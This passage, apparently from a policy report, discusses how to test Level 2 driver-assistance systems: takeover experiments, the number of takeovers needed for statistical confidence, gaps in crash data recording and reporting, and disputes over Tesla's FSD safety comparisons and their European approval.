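| Control afterwards | Lane departures, hardest braking and lowest time to collision in the same minute | No worse than the same people driving by hand, within a margin set beforehand |
| Attention over time | Long glances and total time looking away, in the first week and after three months | No increase beyond a margin set beforehand |

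The test has to last a full minute because steering can take more than half a minute to settle. At Level 2, the minute starts when the hazard comes into view. People who never respond must stay in the results, ranked as slower than everyone who did.

### Surprise, boredom and the people most likely to fail

Nearly all the experiments that Soares and colleagues reviewed began with practice, which usually included taking back control. In 29 of the 36, the car then always issued a takeover request. Only six tested purely silent failures, in which the car issues no request. The literature is therefore least useful for understanding cases like San Antonio.

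People also cope better with failures they can anticipate. In one experiment, drivers looked at the road more and took over sooner when the system reached a known limit than when it malfunctioned. An assessor should keep some scenarios secret from the manufacturer and the participants, and give most weight to each person's first takeover.

A test drive has to be long enough for attention to fade. In one experiment in the review, people reacted more slowly and swerved more sharply after longer periods of automation. Another showed no clear effect of fatigue, possibly because short rests had revived the participants. The San Antonio driver had been travelling for about half an hour, so a ten-minute test would not have reproduced his situation.

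Tired and older users need their own tests because results from young, alert people may not apply to them. In an experiment described by Soares and colleagues, a side activity kept younger drivers from getting drowsy and did not make their takeovers worse. In older drivers, it did not prevent drowsiness and made takeovers worse. Many of the studies recruited whoever was available, and only one considered a driver who might be asleep.

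### How many takeovers are enough

Suppose a design fails in a share *p* of takeovers. The chance that *n* independent takeovers all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, the test must be long enough that a design failing exactly 1 percent of the time would get through without a failure at most one time in 20:

0.99<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

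An assessor needs 299 takeovers without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes 2,995. The number needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate.

Most experiments are small. The 129 in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis averaged about 35 participants each. If 35 people each take over once and all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 8 percent.

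The same sample size is enough to check the slowest users. In 299 independent takeovers, there is a 95 percent chance that the slowest one takes at least as long as the time within which 99 percent of users respond. If the slowest user still took over in time, the design meets the first pass mark.

A test that allows no failures can reject a good design. A design that fails once in 1,000 takeovers has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 299. The assessor could allow one failure, which raises the number of takeovers needed to 473. But the manufacturer must not repeat the test until the design passes, because a design that fails in 1 percent of takeovers would have about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

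This arithmetic assumes that the result of one takeover does not help to predict another. That assumption fails for takeovers by the same driver, because someone who ignores one request may well ignore the next, and practice makes later takeovers faster. Suppose 5 percent of drivers always miss the request and everyone else always responds. If 30 drivers get ten requests each, the test has 300 requests, but there is a 21 percent chance that it includes none of the drivers who miss them. It would then appear to show a failure rate below 1 percent when the true rate is 5 percent.

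Real drivers are less consistent than that, so repeated takeovers still add some information. A common correction divides the number of takeovers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number per driver and *r* is the correlation between two takeovers by the same driver. If *r* is 0.3, 300 takeovers by 30 drivers give about as much information as 81 independent ones, which can rule out only failure rates above 3.6 percent. The simplest solution is to recruit 299 drivers and count one takeover from each. If the pass mark must also hold for drivers over 70, the assessor needs 299 drivers in that age group too.

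Road trials have the same problem. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, reports that its engineering drivers covered about 1.28 million km with FSD in eight European countries without a collision due to the system's performance. Tesla's North American figures imply roughly 1.3 collisions per million km, including minor ones, for manually driven cars with modern safety features. At that rate, manual driving over the same distance would result in fewer than two collisions on average, with about a one-in-five chance of none. The trial is also a poor guide to how well ordinary owners supervise, because its drivers were professionals.

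### What crash records leave out

Once a car is on sale, its owners' driving produces far more evidence than any trial could, if someone records it. Nearly all new American cars have an event data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed just before a crash. A 2024 rule extended the required recording from 5 to 20 seconds and raised the rate from two to ten readings a second, but it does not require the recorder to store whether the automation was on. European recorders must store the state of all safety and crash-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash, which in effect covers Level 2 automation.

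In the two BlueCruise crashes, NTSB investigators depended on data Ford had recorded voluntarily. Without Ford's help, they could not have established that the automation was on. In Philadelphia, the main module kept only two seconds of data from before the crash, too little to tell how long another car had hidden the stopped vehicles. NHTSA had planned to consider requiring data on automation but dropped the plan in 2025.

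Since 2021 an NHTSA order has also required manufacturers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The order covers crashes that involve a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a vehicle towed away, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. But a manufacturer can report only the crashes it knows about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB contacted it. Its cars did not transmit whether the airbags had deployed.

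By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 percent of the total, while nine other carmakers had each reported fewer than ten. Yet in one survey of major manufacturers, which did not include Tesla, more than half of new cars had Level 2 equipment. Tesla's systems may crash more often or cover more distance, but its count may also be higher because its cars send back crash data, which was the source of 83 percent of its reports. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many Level 2 crashes. Ranking manufacturers by the number of reports could therefore favor those that know least about how their cars perform.

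The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes and to record warnings, faults and whether the automation was on. That would make the crash counts more complete, but it would not supply the distance driven, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal have urged NHTSA to collect distances too, as well as road types and incidents that did not end in a crash (Senator Markey's office, 2026). NHTSA regards the reports as an early warning of defects, not as a basis for comparing manufacturers.

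The public may learn little even from a reported crash. According to the senators, Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds details of its crashes as confidential business information. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two crashes in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, for reasons that Tesla redacted.

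### The dispute over Tesla's safety figures

In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief said a car using FSD was ten times safer. The company revised its method in November and now claims FSD is seven times safer than the average American driver, or about 85 percent fewer crashes. A Reuters investigation published by Carrier Management in May 2026 found several faults in these comparisons.

The largest fault in the comparison was that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but used national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. A University of Michigan researcher who counted only airbag crashes for both groups found that Teslas using FSD or Autopilot went about three times as far between them as the average car, not ten times. He did not conclude that FSD was three times safer, because other faults remained. For example,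 Teslas are 4.1 years old on average and American vehicles 12.8, so many of the other vehicles lack automatic emergency braking.

Tesla also attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the five seconds before impact, while the federal reporting order uses 30 seconds. Tesla's window includes crashes in which the driver grabs the wheel just before impact. But if a driver takes over poorly and loses control ten seconds later, while still correcting the steering, Tesla would count the crash as manual driving. The senators add that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman credits Tesla with counting crashes regardless of fault but considers its comparison overstated.

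Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. NHTSA said it was reviewing the senators' letter, according to Kirkham (2026), in *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data*. The evidence Tesla prepared for European regulators does meet some of the objections, because it compares airbag crashes with airbag crashes, separates types of road and uses other Teslas with modern safety features as the baseline. These are its North American results for January to October 2025:

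| Type of road | FSD: crashes per 100 million km | Manual: crashes per 100 million km | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motorways | 7.3 | 13.2 | −45% |
| Main roads | 8.9 | 28.5 | −69% |
| Urban through streets | 23.8 | 47.2 | −50% |
| Local streets | 37.1 | 62.1 | −40% |

Separating the roads matters because 63 percent of the distance driven with FSD is on motorways, compared with 46 percent of the distance driven manually. With all roads combined, FSD has 61 percent fewer crashes than manual driving. If the manual figures are adjusted to the mix of roads on which people use FSD, the difference shrinks to 49 percent.

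That is still a large difference, and much better evidence than the headline claim. But Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or how complex the situation is, and that drivers may choose easier conditions for FSD. Suppose that crashes are four times as frequent in difficult conditions, and that these conditions make up 30 percent of the distance driven by hand on local streets but only 5 percent of the distance driven with FSD. FSD would then have about 40 percent fewer crashes per mile without being safer in any conditions. Nobody has shown that the real proportions are like this, but the published figures do not rule it out.

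The figures have become important in Europe, where the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved FSD in April 2026. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla had shown its disputed statistics to Swedish and Dutch officials. RDW responds to the charge that it relied on the manufacturer in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It carried out more than 1,000 of its own test runs, checked how Tesla collected its data, and compared FSD test cars in Europe with recent Teslas without the system.

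SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026) reports that the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, says RDW has not published its test criteria or results. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* calls for evidence that driver assistance adds to the benefit of emergency braking and lane-departure prevention, which are already mandatory. Member states may vote on EU-wide approval of Tesla's system on 15 December, according to Mannes's *EU may vote on authorising Tesla assisted-driving system at Dec 15 meeting*.

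On 1 September Tesla announced that cars using FSD in five European countries had 4.1 times fewer collisions than manually driven Teslas. Reuters reported that this was based on 12 FSD collisions in more than 100 million km. With so few collisions, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2.3 to 8, ignoring any uncertainty in the manual figure. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but drivers' choice of when to use FSD could explain part of it.

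A fair comparison needs the same definition of a crash on both sides, similar cars and drivers, and similar roads, weather and traffic. It also needs to count crashes for longer after the automation switches off, and to use data that outsiders can check. The IIHS came closer to this by comparing older Nissan and BMW models with Level 2 systems to the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features. According to the NTSB, the Level 2 cars did not have lower crash rates, though their systems were much less capable than FSD.

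A manufacturer could run a better test by giving the feature to a randomly chosen half of the owners who want it and comparing all driving by the two groups, whether the automation is on or off. Including all driving would prevent the feature from looking better just because drivers switch it off when the road gets difficult.

### Why a low crash rate does not show that supervision works

A Level 2 car's crash rate depends on how often the car makes a dangerous mistake and how often the driver corrects it. Suppose one car makes ten dangerous mistakes per million km and its drivers correct 99 percent of them. Another makes 0.2 per million km, and its drivers correct half. Both cars crash 0.1 times per million km, so the crash rate alone doesn't show how well drivers supervise.

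If a software update adds one new dangerous mistake per million km to each car, the first car's crash rate rises from 0.1 to 0.11 and the second's rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The second car's drivers have also had less reason to stay alert.

Tesla attributes its low crash rates to the combination of the system, the driver's ability to take over and driver monitoring. As evidence that drivers pay attention, it reports that only 2.5 percent of 513 million lane changes by FSD came within seven seconds after an attention warning. But a lack of warnings is weak evidence of attention, since Ford's system gave the San Antonio driver none in the five seconds before he crashed. Tesla also found that drivers using FSD checked a mirror, side window or screen before a lane change at least as often as people driving by hand. These were engineering drivers, though Tesla says that rides with untrained drivers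 gave consistent results.

To judge the supervision, the assessor needs to know how many dangerous mistakes the car made and what share of them the driver corrected before emergency braking or a crash. The car can record each intervention with a few seconds of video, and independent reviewers can sort the necessary ones from the merely cautious. They also need to review a random sample of ordinary driving, because there is no intervention to record when the driver misses a mistake that happens to do no harm. If the share that drivers correct falls from 95 to 80 percent over their first three months, the assessor should reject the design even if nobody has crashed.
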